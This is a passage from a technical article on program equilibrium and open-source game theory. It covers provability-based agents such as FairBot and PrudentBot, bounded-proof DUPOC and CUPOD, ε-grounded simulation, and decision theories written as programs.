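| all later worlds | D | C |

FairBot ends up defecting against a program that cooperates with it. The contrarian's cooperation begins only at world 2, so PA can't prove it, and FairBot cooperates only when PA has a proof. (Arbital's entry treats the contrarian's formula, ¬□□⊥, as false, but it is true from world 2 onwards.)

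### PrudentBot's matches

```
PrudentBot
input: the opponent's source code X
if PA proves that X(PrudentBot) = C
   and PA+1 proves that X(DefectBot) = D:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

A proof of A in PA+1 amounts to a proof in PA of "if PA is consistent, then A". PrudentBot's formula is therefore

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

We can call the part before the ∧ the cooperation test and the part after it the DefectBot test. The cooperation test makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason that FairBot is.

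Suppose PrudentBot plays FairBot. The DefectBot test looks at FairBot's match with DefectBot, in which FairBot plays C, D, D and so on. The test uses the statement "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot". This is true at world 0, because PA is inconsistent there, and at every later world, because FairBot defects there. FairBot therefore passes the test at every world, and only the cooperation test remains. PrudentBot cooperates at a world if FairBot has cooperated at all lower worlds, and vice versa.

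| World | FairBot against DefectBot | DefectBot test | PrudentBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | pass | C | C |
| 1 | D | pass | C | C |
| 2 | D | pass | C | C |
| all later worlds | D | pass | C | C |

PrudentBot cooperates with itself in the same way. Against DefectBot its moves are C, D, D and so on, like FairBot's, so it passes its own DefectBot test.

CooperateBot passes the cooperation test at every world, because it always cooperates. The second test requires the statement "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" to be true at every lower world. That statement is true only at world 0, so CooperateBot passes the second test at worlds 0 and 1 and fails it from world 2 onwards.

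| World | "If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" | DefectBot test | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | pass | C |
| 1 | false | pass | C |
| 2 | false | fail | D |
| all later worlds | false | fail | D |

PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, though it takes PA+2 to prove that it does.

These results determine the scores for a small tournament with Howard's payoffs, in which each program also plays a copy of itself. Each row shows what one program earns against each opponent:

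| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every program here, and better against CooperateBot. But its tests are only a proxy for whether it could defect without being punished. For example, a program that defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everyone else passes both tests. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with it, even though PrudentBot could have defected and gotten 3.

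### Why the DefectBot test uses PA+1

PrudentBot uses PA for one test and PA+1 for the other because it couldn't cooperate with FairBot if it used PA for both. To cooperate, it needs a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBot's search fails. PA can't prove that, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so the proof is easy.

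In the table, the simplified DefectBot test is □¬X(DB). FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so it fails this test at every later world:

| World | FairBot against DefectBot | Test using only PA | Simplified PrudentBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | pass | C | C |
| 1 | D | fail | D | C |
| 2 | D | fail | D | D |
| all later worlds | D | fail | D | D |

The simplified program would also defect against copies of itself, as LaVictoire and colleagues point out, since PA can't prove that those copies defect against DefectBot.

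PrudentBot's DefectBot test can also use systems stronger than PA+1, and Barasz and colleagues note that these let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it exploitable. One such opponent is a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. Against DefectBot, it plays C at worlds 0 and 1 and D at every later world, because PA+1 is still inconsistent at world 1. PA+1 therefore can't prove that this program defects against DefectBot, so the standard PrudentBot defects against it, and it defects in return. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the test would cooperate with it, as would the original FairBot. The original FairBot therefore does better than the standard PrudentBot against this opponent. The Arbital entry's statement that PrudentBot dominates FairBot is true only for a limited set of opponents, like the four in the small tournament.

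### What a modal agent can detect

Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviorally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. They proved that a modal agent makes the same move against behaviorally equivalent opponents. This is because a modal agent's formula mentions only its opponent's moves in certain matches. If PA proves that two opponents make the same moves in those matches, replacing one with the other does not change the formula's value.

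CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that plays identically.

Why does PrudentBot need to mention DefectBot at all? A simpler program might look only at how its opponent treats the program itself. Barasz and colleagues proved that no program of this kind can do what PrudentBot does: **any rank-0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.**

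The proof is short. Let X be a rank-0 agent, so that X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X)) for some formula φ.

1. CooperateBot always cooperates with X, so X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so X(FB) ↔ φ(□X(FB)).
3. By assumption, PA proves X(FB). By Löb's first condition, it also proves □X(FB).
4. PA therefore proves that □X(FB) is equivalent to ⊤, and step 2 becomes X(FB) ↔ φ(⊤).
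5. By steps 1 and 4, X makes the same move against both opponents, so X cooperates with CooperateBot.

The assumption that X *provably* cooperates with FairBot excludes only agents that FairBot defects against, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that PA can prove cooperate with it. A rank-0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, since both provably cooperate with that agent. FairBot and CooperateBot differ in how they treat defectors, but a rank-0 agent cannot check how its opponent plays against other programs.

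### Why no modal agent is best

PrudentBot improves on FairBot against familiar opponents, which raises the question of whether some modal agent is the best possible. No program can do best against every other program, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Luca Anderlini and David Canning published similar impossibility results for games between Turing machines in the early 1990s. Barasz and colleagues hoped that restricting the opponents to modal agents might help, since modal agents can't identify a program by its text. They found three obstacles to a best modal agent.

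**TrollBot** cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

TB(X) ↔ □X(DB)

TrollBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot, which makes those programs exploitable. CooperateBot gets 2 from a match with TrollBot, while DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot each get 1. If five TrollBots join the small tournament above, CooperateBot's total rises from 4 to 14 and PrudentBot's from 8 to 13, so CooperateBot wins.

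The problem extends well beyond one perverse opponent. Barasz and colleagues state that for any two modal agents that don't play identically against all modal agents, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another does the reverse. Some other program can therefore always punish a program for succeeding in a given match, so no definition of "best" can require a program to do at least as well as its rivals against every modal opponent.

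**JustBot** cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

JB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

This is the same condition as FairBot's, so JustBot and FairBot are behaviorally equivalent. But JustBot checks whether X cooperates with FairBot, not whether X cooperates with JustBot itself. An opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text will therefore exploit JustBot. That opponent isn't a modal agent, and no modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents treat JustBot exactly as they treat FairBot. A standard that considers only modal opponents would rate the two equally, even though only FairBot is safe against programs in general.

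**WaitFairBot** is a family of programs with one member for each number K. Writing □ᴷ for K boxes in a row, and WFB for the member with number K, the rule is

WFB(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WFB)).

In the table, WaitFairBot defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K. From world K+1 onwards, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every world from K to the previous one. CooperateBot meets this condition, so the two end up cooperating.

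Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They omitted the proof because of its length, but the table shows why the claim holds. Let X be a modal agent whose moves against DefectBot have settled on D by world n, and choose K to be at least n. Up to world K, WaitFairBot defects against every program, just as DefectBot does. X's move at world K depends only on moves at lower worlds, so X defects there, as it would against DefectBot. WaitFairBot cooperates at later worlds only if X cooperates at world K, so it defects at all of them.

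Using a stronger proof system only moves the problem to larger values of K. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+m reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if m is greater than K, and otherwise both defect. For any m, it therefore fails to cooperate with infinitely many WaitFairBots.

The same difficulty is worse in other games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that for any finite set of modal agents on one side, a single modal agent on the other side beats them all. At each world, the winning agent makes the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the previous world. Every opponent in the set eventually settles on a move, so the agent eventually settles on the reply that beats it. To keep the agent modal, it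 is designed to stop updating once all the opponents have settled. Choosing a modal agent at random doesn't help the other submitter, because a large enough finite set contains nearly all of the probability. Each submitter can therefore win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 against any fixed strategy of the other, so the game has no equilibrium. An equilibrium exists again if the modal agents themselves can randomise.

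Changing the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs can also make PrudentBot less attractive. The same post considers a version in which a defector gets 10 against a cooperator. Two PrudentBots still form an equilibrium and earn 2 each. But the submitters could average 5 each if one program always exploited the other and chance decided which. They can achieve this in equilibrium, but only by randomising over modal agents of unlimited rank. Neither submitter can get more than 2 in equilibrium by choosing among agents up to some fixed rank.

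### Do the troublesome opponents matter?

Barasz and colleagues replied that PrudentBot may be "good enough" for the modal agents one would expect to meet. Some of these, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore predictions of what others will do, while others, like FairBot and PrudentBot, use them sensibly. They did not expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They wondered whether anyone could formalize this reasoning, and listed finding a natural definition of optimality among modal agents as their first open problem.

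The reply is reasonable for TrollBot, which rewards a program for being exploitable. It is weaker against the limit WaitFairBot illustrates. A FairBot that uses PA+1 is an ordinary cooperative program, and two researchers could easily choose different proof systems. Yet this FairBot and the standard PrudentBot defect against each other. Whether an opponent counts as natural also depends on who wrote it. The second program in Oesterheld's series cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. It works much like TrollBot, but an author might submit it for strategic reasons.

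Nobody appears to have made the reply precise since. The Arbital entry reports that no good criterion of optimality exists. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the 2013 workshop where the work on modal agents began, commented below the entry that the evidence points away from any "deeply useful form of optimality" in these games. The researcher had turned to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, because these algorithms can do more than provability logic. A comment on the Alignment Forum post likewise called studying matches between modal agents "increasingly deprecated" in favour of logical inductors.

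More recent work on proof-searching programs has focused on other questions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to verify results about programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents FairBot's cooperation with itself as a surprising theorem and poses the open problem of determining how long a proof FairBot must be able to search for before it cooperates with its copy.

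## Cooperation with limited proofs or random simulation

Without a limit on proof length, FairBot and PrudentBot can't run on a real computer, because a failed search never ends. A program can avoid this by searching only for proofs up to a fixed length, or by running its opponent's code instead, with a random rule that eventually stops the simulations.

### FairBot with a proof budget

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limited FairBot to searching for proofs of at most k characters. Critch counted characters rather than lines because even a three-line proof can be too long for any computer to store. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call this program DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") and pair it with CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection").

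```
DUPOC(k)
input: the opponent's source code X
search for a proof of at most k characters that X(DUPOC(k)) = C
if there is one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect

CUPOD(k)
input: the opponent's source code X
search for a proof of at most k characters that X(CUPOD(k)) = D
if there is one:
    defect
else:
    cooperate
```

If the proof system is sound, then for every k, DUPOC(k) is unexploitable, like FairBot, and CUPOD(k) never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. The budget k does affect other outcomes. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because ten characters are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

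When DUPOC(k) plays its own copy, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Each program needs a short proof that the other cooperates. Such a proof seems to require showing that the other program's search succeeds, which would require showing that the first program's search succeeds, and so on without end. Most people therefore expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

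### Löb's theorem with lengths

Löb's original theorem is not enough here, because it shows that a proof exists but not that the proof fits the budget. Raising the budget k doesn't automatically help, because k is part of DUPOC's code, so changing it also changes the statement to be proved. Critch solved this by proving the statement for all sufficiently large k at once.

Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the form that DUPOC needs, the bounded theorem is:

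**If the system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a threshold beyond which it proves p(k) for all k.**

For DUPOC, p(k) is the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". The system can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) from the program's code, so the theorem implies that p(k) holds for every k above the threshold.

The proof has the same structure as Löb's but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a second, much smaller budget m, which we can take to be (log k)².

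1. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) that the system proves equivalent to □ₘψ(k) → p(k), for all k at once.
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most m characters. The system can write out a check of that proof, and the check proves □ₘψ(k). Combining the two with step 1 gives a proof of p(k).
3. The length of the combined proof is m, plus the length of the check, plus some multiple of log k for writing the number k. If k is large enough, the total is less than k. Then □ₖp(k) holds, and by the theorem's assumption so does p(k).
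4. Steps 2 and 3 prove □ₘψ(k) → p(k) for all large k. By step 1, this is the same as proving ψ(k). The proof treats k as a variable, so it has a fixed length.
5. To get ψ(k) for a particular k, we only have to substitute the number, which takes about log k more characters. If k is large enough, the result is shorter than m characters, so □ₘψ(k) holds and step 4 gives p(k).

"Large enough" therefore means that the lengths in steps 3 and 5 fit their budgets. Step 3 depends on how much longer the check of a proof is than the proof. Critch expected the check's length to grow in proportion to the proof's in well-designed systems, and Critch and colleagues assumed that it does. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved that, in their own system, the check of a proof of n characters is at most about n¹⁶ characters long. That bound is still enough, because (log k)³² is eventually smaller than k, but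 even if we ignore all the constants, this happens only once k passes 2²⁵⁶. This figure comes from a loose estimate and is a poor guide to DUPOC's real threshold, which nobody has calculated.

The two programs don't need to have the same code or the same budget. Critch proved that any two programs cooperate if their budgets are large enough and each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does. The theorem gives each program an extra allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code, because a proof about the opponent has to specify that code. Writing a budget of n into the code takes about log n characters. If the effort of checking a proof is proportional to its length, an allowance of seven times the square of the code's length is enough.

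These programs are impractical to run as written. The search that Critch and colleagues wrote out tries every string of printable characters in alphabetical order, and there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ such strings with 1,000 characters. The theorem holds for any search order, though, and if both programs tried the proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DUPOCs with a more efficient search could cooperate on an ordinary home computer, but left this as an open problem.

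### DUPOC against CUPOD

As with unlimited searches, swapping cooperation and defection turns the proof that two copies of the default defector cooperate into a proof that two copies of CUPOD(k) defect once k is large, even though CUPOD(k) cooperates by default.

A match between DUPOC and CUPOD is harder to settle. If the searches were unlimited, the table method for modal agents would give DUPOC the column C, D, D and so on, and CUPOD the column D, C, C and so on, so DUPOC would exploit CUPOD. But the logic behind those tables ignores proof length. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the outcome is the same when the searches are limited, but they could not prove it.

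Soundness rules out one case. If both searches succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would have a proof that DUPOC defects, which would be false. That leaves three possible outcomes:

| Search that succeeds | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC's only | C | C |
| CUPOD's only | D | D |
| neither | D | C |

Critch and colleagues explained why the programs' symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that their searches both succeed or both fail. Swapping C and D turns one program's code into the other's, but both programs use the same proof checker, in which C and D are not swapped. If the proof system writes C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a proof about cooperation might be slightly shorter than the matching proof about defection, and only the shorter one might fit within the length limit.

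In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by constructing a proof system in which the two moves play identical roles. It is Peano Arithmetic with a constant for each move and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is its number of symbols, and every symbol counts the same. The argument then has four steps:

1. Take any proof in the system and swap the two constants throughout. The axioms of arithmetic don't mention the constants, and the new axiom appears in the system in both its original and its swapped form. The rules of logic treat all constants alike. The result is therefore a proof of the swapped statement, with exactly the same length.
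2. The swap must also turn DUPOC into CUPOD wherever a statement mentions it. A swap would leave an ordinary Gödel number unchanged, so the system names each program by an expression that contains the two constants. Swapping them turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k).
3. DUPOC searches for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC". The swapped version of this statement is "DUPOC defects against CUPOD", which is exactly what CUPOD tries to prove. By step 1, both searches succeed or both fail.
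4. They can't both succeed, so both fail. DUPOC then defects by default and CUPOD cooperates by default.

This holds for every k. With Howard's payoffs, DUPOC's submitter gets 3 and CUPOD's gets 0. The theorem applies only to proof systems with this symmetry, and in other systems a small difference in length could still decide the match.

Duclaux and colleagues verified the result in Lean, with about 159,000 lines of code. The researchers designed the definitions and the theorem statements, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the rest in about two months. Since Lean checks the proofs, a sceptical reader has to examine only ten basic definitions and the theorem statements. The Lean code proves how the programs' searches would end without running them, because running them would take far too long.

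The project also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They had said that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but with a large enough proof budget it defects against every program. If there is a proof that DIMCID defects, then "I cooperate" is provably false and the conditional is provably true, so DIMCID defects. Löb's theorem then implies that DIMCID does defect.

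### Proving that a search fails

In the match between DUPOC and CUPOD, either program could have changed the outcome by proving, within its own budget, that the other's search fails. When a search fails, the system can always prove it by checking every string of k characters, since there are finitely many. But that proof is far longer than k characters, and it is not clear when a shorter one exists.

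Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so the search must fail and the program defects. The statement that the program defects against its copy is therefore true, but it has no proof of k characters or fewer.

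Other cases depend on an unsolved problem about consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction". Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any such proof needs at least nᶜ characters, for some constant c greater than zero. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether a proof of about n characters exists, and call this the bounded consistency problem. If there were a contradiction within a program's search budget, the program could use it to prove anything, so its search would succeed. In many matches, proving that a search with budget k fails therefore also proves that no proof of about k characters ends in a contradiction.

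One such match is between DUPOC and a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD. The program finds no such proof against DUPOC, so it cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove, within k characters, that the program's proof search fails.

PrudentBot faces the same difficulty, because a version with budget k must prove that DUPOC(k)'s search fails against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that if such proofs fit the budget, PrudentBot(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k) and with a copy of itself for large k, and that if they don't, it defects against both. Nobody yet knows whether they fit, and so whether this version of PrudentBot works as designed.

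The difficulty arises partly because Duclaux and colleagues use the same proof system for both of PrudentBot's tests. The original PrudentBot used PA+1 for its DefectBot test, which also avoids the problem here. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, and from this it can give a single short proof that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot for every k.

### Simulation that stops at random

A program can only prove things about code that it can analyse. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, although running the network is easy. Running the opponent is no use if two programs simulate each other forever, but a small change prevents that. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, studied this program, the ε-grounded FairBot:

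```
ε-grounded FairBot
input: the opponent's source code X
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run X on the code of ε-grounded FairBot and copy its move
```

When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

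Let L be the expected length of the chain, measured as the number of programs that run, including the first. The first program always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same expected length. So L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, an average of 100 programs run.

Now suppose one submitter keeps this program and the other replaces it with a program that cooperates with probability p. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With Howard's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player starts from 1 point, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the other player cooperates. The expected payoff of the submitter who switched is therefore

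1 − p + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, the expected payoff increases with p, so the best choice is to cooperate with certainty and get 2. Two ε-grounded FairBots are then a program equilibrium. If ε is above 1/2, the program cooperates so often without simulating its opponent that defecting against it, as DefectBot does, pays more than cooperating. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs, and is 2/3 for the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 that Oesterheld uses.

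Unlike FairBot, this program can be exploited, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the simulations longer:

| ε | Average number of programs run against a copy | DefectBot's expected score | Own expected score against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

Oesterheld compares this program, too, to tit-for-tat, with the innermost simulation as the first round. The method also works for other two-player games and for other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move.

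Simulation also allows a more gradual response than proof. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates only 95 per cent of the time. DUPOC can't prove that such an opponent will cooperate, so it always defects. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates with it 95.5 per cent of the time. Proof-based programs can be more tolerant too. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two copies of this version both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent.

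### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate, and each simulation may start two more. Let h be the probability that the process ends. It ends at once with probability ε, and otherwise both simulations must end, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below 1/2, h is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the programs reach a decision only one time in nine.

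Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the explosion and works in some games. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating gives everyone 1 point and defecting gives the defector 2. If every program copies a randomly chosen opponent, cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. But this method fails if players have to punish a particular culprit. Suppose player 1 can take points from player 2 or player 3, and sees player 2 defect in a simulation. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked or may only be punishing player 3, and player 1 can't tell which from one simulation.

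To solve this, Cooper and colleagues give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it moves without simulating anything. If there are T, it simulates all the programs at each of T earlier time steps, by giving them the same sequence with some of its first numbers removed. The simulated programs have fewer steps left, so they all stop together. They can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, because a shortened random sequence looks like any other. Each program gets a history of simulated moves, like that of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, and can check who defected first.

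A naive implementation repeats the same simulations so often that its expected running time is infinite for small ε, although the programs halt with probability 1. If the programs store and reuse their results, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

With shared randomness, simulation-based programs can sustain almost all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can. Cooper and colleagues proved that the simulation-based programs can achieve any expected payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their random choices, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax value. Tennenholtz's theorem also allows a player to get exactly the minimax value, but it doesn't cover payoffs that require coordinated randomising.

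Simulation can do less if each program has its own private random numbers. It still works well in games where a player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs. In these games, the programs can sustain any payoffs that independent randomising can produce, again if everyone gets strictly more than their minimax value. Simulation is therefore no better than text matching at selecting a fair outcome. For example, it can sustain an equilibrium in which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates 60 per cent of the time, giving Row 2.4 and Column 1.2.

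Other games are harder, as Cooper and colleagues show with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two do, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. If only one does, the lawyer can't stop a defector. The threat of two pirates hiring lawyers should keep everyone cooperating, and with shared randomness it does.

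With private random numbers, the two pirates who need to act together may not notice a defection at the same time. Cooper and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition about halting, programs that use one another's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation here. Each program's random numbers determine its depth, the number of layers of simulation it runs. If a program defects only at depth t or more, another program can detect this only if its own depth is at least t + 1.

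Let t be the largest number such that pirate 1 has depth t or more with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects exactly when its depth is at least t. Only the lawyers can deter pirate 1, because it is first in line for the 14 pieces and so threatening to defect in return is useless. Let a be the probability that pirate 1 defects and b the probability that pirate 2 notices, and suppose pirate 3 always notices. Pirate 1 gains 4 pieces by defecting when pirate 2 doesn't notice, and loses 1 whenever both of the others hire lawyers. Its average gain is 4a(1 − b) − b, so deterrence requires b to be at least 4a/(4a + 1), which is at least 3/4. Pirate 2 must therefore have depth t + 1 or more with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect at those depths, and by the same reasoning pirate 1 would need depth t + 2 or more with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts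 the choice of t.

Even with two players, private randomness can keep a fair outcome from being an equilibrium, though a second simulation sometimes helps. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it. If player 1 sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep everything or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 returns $4. If player 2's program keeps everything with probability g and otherwise returns $4, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − g)(2 + 4g). At g = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning $4. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if player 2 returns $4 in both, the payoff falls to (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is never above $2. The fair outcome is then an equilibrium if player 2's program always returns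 $4. Which outcomes simulation can sustain in general without shared randomness is still an open question.

### When provers meet simulators

Two researchers might each choose a robust program, one based on proofs and the other on simulation. Oesterheld showed in the 2022 note on compatibility that these programs can cooperate. The note does not account for limits on proof length.

When DUPOC plays against an ε-grounded FairBot, let A be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate. If A is provable, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, either outright or by copying DUPOC's move. So the statement □A → A is provable, and by Löb's theorem A is provable as well. Both programs therefore cooperate. The simulations don't go on forever, because DUPOC searches for a proof instead of running its opponent.

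The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It therefore defects against an ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxed the test so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The adjusted PrudentBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. It still defects against CooperateBot for any θ above zero, since CooperateBot never defects.

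Under this condition, and if ε is also small enough given the payoffs, any two of DUPOC, the adjusted PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium. The same is true if we add CIMCIC, a program that searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates.

The ε-grounded FairBot can even cooperate with CUPOD, which DUPOC exploits. If CUPOD looks for a proof that its opponent is certain to defect, it can't find one, because the ε-grounded FairBot always has some chance of cooperating. CUPOD therefore cooperates by default, and the ε-grounded FairBot copies it.

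## Causal and timeless decision theory written as programs

FairBot, DUPOC and PrudentBot follow rules written for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a decision theory is meant to handle any game by comparing the outcomes of the available acts. In the spring of 2012, a year before the work on modal agents began, LaVictoire tried to write programs that do this. He described them in a series of posts that followed his primer and shared its title, *Decision Theories*. He started with the most obvious algorithm, looked for matches in which it would do badly, and changed it until it did better.

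### The imagined tournament

Each submitter enters one program, which plays a series of two-player games that the submitter doesn't know in advance. Both programs can read each other's code and the code of the game, and the payoffs depend only on the two moves. The programs may randomise, but they have no memory of earlier rounds and can't modify themselves. Most opponents come from other submitters who want prizes for themselves. The organiser adds some test programs, such as CooperateBot and a Newcomb predictor, and perhaps some exact copies of a submitter's own program. The submitter doesn't collect the copies' prizes, and a program can't determine whether it is the original. There are plenty of prizes, so submitters aim for a high average payoff rather than trying to beat the other programs.

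One reader objected that no theory could be the right one for such a tournament, since someone could always enter a program that punishes programs using that theory. LaVictoire replied that no program written to maximise its own payoff would do this, and he left such opponents out of his comparisons. He was interested in extensional problems (also called fair problems), whose rewards depend only on what an agent does, not on how its code is written.

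Call the submitter's program X and its opponent Y, and let U(x, y) be X's payoff when X plays x and Y plays y. Every algorithm in the series contains an "inference module", a component that answers questions about code, for example by searching for proofs within a time limit. The module may return "unknown", but it must never return a wrong answer. Some unknowns are inevitable, because a programmer can write an opponent that runs the same module on itself and then does the opposite of the answer. The algorithms all use the same kind of module and differ only in the queries they send it.

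### Naive decision theory and spurious counterfactuals

```
Naive decision theory
for each move x:
    try to prove a statement "if X outputs x, then U = u"
if there is a proof for every x:
    output the x with the highest u
else:
    play a Nash equilibrium strategy
```

Suppose X plays alone and gets $1 for outputting a or $10 for outputting b. It should prove "if X outputs a, then U = 1" and "if X outputs b, then U = 10", and then output b. But another run is just as consistent:

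1. X proves "X outputs a".
2. X proves "if X outputs a, then U = 1".
3. X proves "if X outputs b, then U = 0".
4. X compares 1 with 0 and outputs a.

Line 3 is true even though b pays $10, because X does not output b, and in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. The inference module has therefore made no mistake. Line 3 is a spurious counterfactual, a statement that an act would turn out badly that is true only because the agent will not do it. A sound module can produce such statements only about moves that X does not output.

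The example does not explain how X could arrive at line 1, since X outputs a only because of the later lines. LaVictoire suspected that a hostile programmer could bring this about. A reader doubted it, because anything that made the genuine proof longer seemed to make the spurious one longer too. Slepnev settled the question the next day with a proof, which he published as *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent first checks a proof that a separate program, Q, hands to it:

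```
World
if Agent(Q()) = 1:
    pay 5
else:
    pay 10

Agent
input: a proof P
if P validly proves, for some act a and payoff u, that
   "if Agent(Q()) = a, the world pays u,
    and if Agent(Q()) ≠ a, the world pays at most u":
    output a
else:
    choose an act in some other way
```

Let S be the statement "if the agent outputs 1, the world pays 5, and if it doesn't, the world pays at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of S. The argument then runs as follows:

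1. Suppose S has a proof. Q finds it and hands it to the agent, which outputs 1.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true because the agent did not output anything else. So S is true.
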